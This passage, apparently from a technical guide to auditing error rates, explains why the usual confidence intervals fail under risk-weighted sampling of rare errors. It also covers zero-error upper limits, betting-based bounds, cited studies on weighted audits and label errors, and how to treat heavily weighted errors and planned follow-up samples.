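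How much this matters depends on what a review requires of the person whose case is reviewed. Labelling a sampled image on Pinterest requires nothing from the people who saw it. Reviewing a benefit advance can delay money that the claimant needs, and DWP's fairness assessment takes the timeliness of payments into account. An auditor can avoid such delays by checking the randomly selected cases after payment, if the file contains enough information. The burden is harder to avoid when a tax audit requires the taxpayer to produce records, so the tax agency has a stronger reason to keep the randomly selected share small.

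## Intervals and follow-up when low-risk reviews find few errors

Auditors usually report an estimate with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it should contain the true rate in 95% of audits. The usual interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the estimate's standard deviation, estimated from the sample. In a risk-weighted audit for rare errors, this interval can miss the true rate more often than it contains it.

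### Why the usual interval fails

Under independent selection, the standard estimate of the variance uses only the errors found. With wᵢ for the weight of an error:

Estimated variance = (1/N²) × Σ wᵢ(wᵢ − 1), over the errors found

This formula is unbiased for the same reason as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and has the same weakness. A band in which reviewers find no errors adds nothing to the estimated variance, as if the auditor knew the band had none.

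A typical risk-only audit in the worked example finds 150 errors in the high band, 5 in the medium band and none in the low band. The estimate is 0.194%, and the whole interval, from 0.110% to 0.277%, is just below the true rate of 0.28%. If the audit finds one low-band error, the interval runs from −4.1% to 13.5%, which contains the true rate but is too wide to be useful.

Overall, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate in roughly 40% of audits under the risk-only design and roughly 60% with a uniform share of 20%. Even a uniform design reaches only about 91%, because it finds fewer than six errors on average. These figures are approximate because they treat the numbers of errors found in the medium and low bands as Poisson counts. When an interval from either risk-weighted design misses the true rate, it nearly always lies below it. If 1% of the decisions in the low band were wrong,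 the interval would contain the true rate in only about 18% of risk-only audits, compared with about 88% with the 20% uniform share.

Mixing limits the variance, but the interval also assumes that repeated estimates would follow a bell curve. With λ = 0.2, the audit finds about 0.4 low-band errors on average, and each one adds 2,394 to the estimated total. The band usually contributes 0, sometimes 2,394 and occasionally 4,788, a distribution far from a bell curve. Skalnes and Oberst prove that weighted estimates approach a bell curve as the population grows, under a condition that the mixture's floor meets. But with the same probabilities and error rates, the audit would need about 27 million decisions and 53,000 reviews to find even ten low-band errors on average.

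Liu and Fan found the same problem in simulations of missing data, where each of 2,000 values had its own probability of being observed. Intervals based on the bell curve contained the true average much too rarely when 10% of the values had a probability below 1%, but worked well when only 0.1% of the values had such a low probability. Resampling, which estimates variation by drawing repeatedly from the data, improved the intervals in the 10% case. It would not help an auditor who found no low-band errors, because the resamples would contain none either.

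The usual interval can work well when no single unit dominates. In two populations simulated by Strief and Meeden, nominal 95% intervals around the Horvitz–Thompson estimate contained the true value 94% and 96% of the time. When they rescaled the weights to sum to the population size but kept intervals of almost the same length, coverage was 89.6% in one population and 99.8% in the other. An auditor whose software rescales weights therefore needs a variance formula that matches the rescaled estimate.

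### What zero errors can establish

The auditor can avoid the missing variance by calculating a limit for the low band directly. Suppose a share p of the band is wrong and the audit reviews n of its decisions, all with the same chance of selection. The probability of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

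The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. With zero errors in 20 reviews, the upper limit on the low band's error rate is 13.9%. The band contains 90% of all decisions, so it could add as much as 12.5 percentage points to the overall error rate. With zero errors in 376 reviews, the limit is 0.79%, so the band could add up to 0.71 percentage points.

| Uniform share λ | Low-band reviews | Upper limit for the band if none is wrong | Largest addition to the overall rate | Chance of finding none if 0.1% is wrong |
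|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (risk-only) | 20 | 13.9% | 12.5 pp | 98% |
| 0.1 | 198 | 1.50% | 1.35 pp | 82% |
| 0.2 | 376 | 0.79% | 0.71 pp | 69% |
| 0.5 | 910 | 0.33% | 0.30 pp | 40% |
| 1 (uniform) | 1,800 | 0.17% | 0.15 pp | 17% |

Because the number of low-band reviews varies under independent selection, the auditor should use the actual number when calculating the limit.

The same formula gives a planning rule. If the auditor can tolerate an undetected contribution of t to the overall rate, the band's share of decisions times 3/n must not exceed t. Therefore:

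Reviews needed in the band ≈ 3 × band's share of decisions / tolerated contribution

A tolerance of 0.1 pp requires 3 × 0.9 / 0.001, or about 2,700 low-band reviews, which is more than the whole budget of 2,000. Even if the organisation put every review into the low band, it could only rule out contributions above about 0.135 pp.

The rule gives a minimum sample size because it assumes the reviewers find no errors. If 0.1% of the decisions in the band are wrong, they have only about a 7% chance of finding none in 2,700 reviews. The 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 if they find one error and to 6.3 if they find two. An auditor who expects a few errors in the band therefore needs a larger sample or a looser tolerance.

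Even when a continuous score gives low-risk decisions different inclusion probabilities, an audit can set an upper limit on the number of errors, but only if those probabilities have a floor. The chance that the audit misses all of K errors is at most (1 − floor)ᴷ, so if it finds no errors in a group, the 95% upper limit for that group is about three times the largest weight. With a largest weight of 2,500, that is 7,500 errors, or 0.75 pp.

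### Combining the bands

To get an upper limit for the overall rate, the auditor can calculate a limit for each band, multiply it by the band's share of decisions and add the results. Any of the three limits can be below the band's true rate, so the chances of this happening must add up to at most 5%.

Suppose an audit with λ = 0.2 finds 120 errors in 1,204 high-band reviews, 4 in 420 medium-band reviews and none in 376 low-band reviews. Dividing the 5% equally among the bands gives upper limits on their error rates of about 12.0%, 2.6% and 1.08%. The bands then add at most 0.12, 0.23 and 0.97 percentage points to the overall error rate, so its upper limit is about 1.3%. The usual interval from the same audit ends at 0.27%.

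An unequal division works better here. If the auditor assigns 4% to the low band and 0.5% to each of the others, the overall limit falls to about 1.16%. The audit plan has to specify this division, because an auditor who tries several and reports the lowest result no longer has a 95% limit.

Adding the limits is cautious because it allows for the worst case in all three bands at once. A less cautious method squares the distance from each band's estimate to its 95% limit, sums the squares, and adds the square root of that sum to the overall estimate. This gives about 0.91% here but doesn't guarantee 95% coverage. With either method, the low band accounts for most of the uncertainty.

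### Bounds for weighted samples

Some methods give an interval for the whole weighted sample without assuming a bell curve or separate bands. To use them, the auditor must know the largest value a single review can produce. Suppose the auditor draws n decisions one at a time, with the same relative probabilities as before. Each review gives a value of 0 if the decision is correct and n × weight/N if it is wrong, so the values equal the error rate on average. The largest possible value, B, is 90 under the risk-only design, about 4.8 with λ = 0.2 and 1 under uniform sampling.

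An empirical Bernstein bound combines the observed variance with a term for large values that the sample may have missed. A standard version for n independent draws, with V for the sample variance of the values and δ for the allowed chance of failure, is:

Upper limit = average + √(2V × ln(2/δ)/n) + 7B × ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

With 2,000 reviews and δ = 5%, the last term alone is about 39 percentage points under the risk-only design, 2.1 with the mixture and 0.43 under uniform sampling. The mixture's floor makes the bound usable, though it is still looser than the limits calculated by band.

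Betting-based bounds are often tighter. For each candidate error rate m, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the true rate is lower. After each review, the gambler's money changes as follows:

New wealth = old wealth × [1 + stake × (m − value)]

If m is the true rate, then the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor can therefore reject every candidate rate whose gambler reaches $20. To get the lower limit, the auditor uses a second set of gamblers who bet that the rate is higher, and divides the 5% between the two sides. The result is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each review, with at least a 95% chance that they all contain the true rate, so the auditor may stop at any time.

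The largest weight matters because the gambler may never go into debt. This limits the stake to 1/(B − m), so a review that finds no error can multiply the gambler's wealth by at most B/(B − m). Even if no review finds an error, no betting strategy can bring the upper limit below about 3B/n, which is three times the largest weight divided by the number of decisions. This minimum is 13.5 pp under the risk-only design, 0.72 pp with the mixture and 0.15 pp under uniform sampling.

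*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) developed such bounds for auditors who estimate what share of a company's reported money is misstated. In simulations with 200 transactions, the betting intervals were narrower than empirical Bernstein intervals and a simpler type in every setting. Sampling transactions in proportion to their value required fewer reviews than uniform sampling. Sampling in proportion to value times a risk score reduced the number further when the score was guaranteed to lie within 10% of the true misstatement.

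Without such a guarantee, they advise against basing the sampling on the score, because the auditor must then allow for the worst possible weights, which makes the intervals very wide. Instead, they use the score to adjust the estimate, with a method that learns not to use an uninformative score. In a test on house sales with invented misstatements, this adjustment saved more reviews when the score's correlation with the truth was about 0.82 than when it was 0.71.

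Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, combined betting bounds with a defensive mixture. Their main case was a set of 33,403 wildlife camera records from Kenya, where wrong species labels can change what landowners earn from biodiversity credits. They drew 30% of reviews uniformly and 70% in proportion to each group's size times the predicted standard deviation of its errors, which for rare errors is the square-root rule. They also made the estimate more precise by predicting the remaining errors and updating those predictions after every review.

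The table gives the median number of reviews needed to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence, across 100 runs of at most 5,000 reviews each.

| Dataset | Mixture with 30% uniform | Uniform, same bound | Proportional to predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife records | 603 | 814 | Over 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10N (small images) | 790 | 980 | Over 5,000 |
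| ReImageNet (photographs) | 1,394 | 1,539 | 1,671 |
| CleanCoNLL (names in text) | 281 | 293 | 1,575 |

The mixture needed 26% fewer reviews than uniform sampling on the Kenyan data but only 4% fewer on the text data. The last column uses both the sampling rule and the bound of Shekhar and colleagues, so it does not compare sampling designs alone. An older confidence sequence for uniform samples needed 4,021 reviews on the Kenyan data.

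These results concern error rates that are much easier to estimate than the one in the worked example. The sample sizes that Lin and colleagues give for the ordinary interval imply error rates between about 1% and 19%, and a margin of 2 percentage points can be informative for rates in that range. An auditor estimating a true rate of 0.28% needs a margin of at most 0.2 percentage points.

### When a heavily weighted error turns up

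When an audit finds a low-band error, the auditor should first have a second reviewer check it without seeing the first verdict. If reviewers wrongly flag one correct decision in a thousand, the 376 low-band reviews with λ = 0.2 will produce about 0.4 false alarms on average, as many as the real errors they are expected to find. The second reviewer should also check the low-band decisions judged correct, or a random sample of them, because checking only the apparent errors can lower the estimate but never raise it.

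If the second reviewer confirms the error, it stays in the estimate at full weight unless the audit plan set a cap in advance. An auditor who removed every low-band error as an outlier would report about 0.19% no matter how many errors the band contained.

The report should give the estimate with and without the error, for example "0.43% with the one low-band error found, 0.19% without it". The second figure shows how much the estimate depends on one decision and should not replace the first. The report should also give lower and upper one-sided 95% confidence limits for the low band's error rate. With one error in 376 reviews, these limits are 0.014% and 1.26%. With one error in 20 reviews, they would be 0.26% and 21.6%. Only more low-band reviews can narrow this range.

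### A planned second sample

The audit plan can specify those reviews before anyone knows the results. For example, it could require 200 further low-band reviews if the first sample contains no errors there and 2,700 if it contains at least one. This would add about 980 reviews on average.

A decision's chance of entering the second sample depends on what the first one found, so its weight must depend on this too. The auditor selects at random from the low-band decisions not yet reviewed and calculates:

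Low-band errors = errors found in the first sample + (unreviewed decisions / size of second sample) × errors found in the second

Each error in the first sample now counts once, because the second sample represents all the other decisions. After a first sample of 376, each error in the second sample has a weight of about 333 (899,624/2,700) if the larger sample was triggered, and about 4,498 otherwise. This two-phase estimate is unbiased whatever the first sample found.

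The auditor can average the follow-up estimate with the first sample's ordinary estimate. The auditor must fix each estimate's share before seeing the results, so that they cannot favour whichever estimate is lower. With equal shares, the low band's contribution to the standard deviation falls from 0.147 to 0.112 percentage points.

Skipping the 200 further reviews after a clean first sample biases the estimate of low-band errors downward. Suppose the auditor draws 2,700 more reviews only after finding an error and pools both samples. In the 31% of audits where this happens, the pooled error rate for the band averages about 0.127%, which is too high because these first samples all contained an error. In the other 69%, the auditor reports no low-band errors. Across all audits, the estimate averages about 357 errors, though the band contains 900. If the auditor replaces the first sample's result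 with the second's instead of pooling them, the bias is worse and the average falls to about 282.

The bias arises because the auditor investigates surprisingly high results but accepts low ones. If nobody planned a second sample, the auditor should keep the original estimate as the main result and report the second sample separately. The second sample still gives valid limits for the unreviewed part of the band if the auditor selected it at random and fixed its size beforehand. For example, if 2,700 reviews find no errors, the unreviewed decisions can add at most about 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

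An interval can also be unreliable if the auditor keeps reviewing until the result looks acceptable. Lin and colleagues tested an interval without protection against repeated checks, using it to estimate species diversity from the Kenyan records after 100 reviews and then after every 25 more. With their targeted sampling, the nominal 95.5% interval contained the true value in 96 of 100 runs when the audit stopped at a preset precision. But it contained the true value at every check in only 71 runs, so an auditor free to choose when to stop could have stopped at a wrong interval in the other 29. A confidence sequence lets the auditor stop at any time, as long as the probabilities and stakes for each review are fixed before its result is seen.

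The organisation will also want to find out what caused the error and search for similar decisions. Suppose the 900 low-band errors come from 18 software faults, each affecting 50 decisions. The sampled error leads the auditor to one fault and all 50 of its errors. If the auditor counts each of those 50 once, instead of giving the sampled error its original weight of 2,394, the estimate for the band falls to 50 errors because it leaves out the other 17 faults. The organisation should correct all 50 decisions, but the estimate should include only the sampled error, at its original weight.
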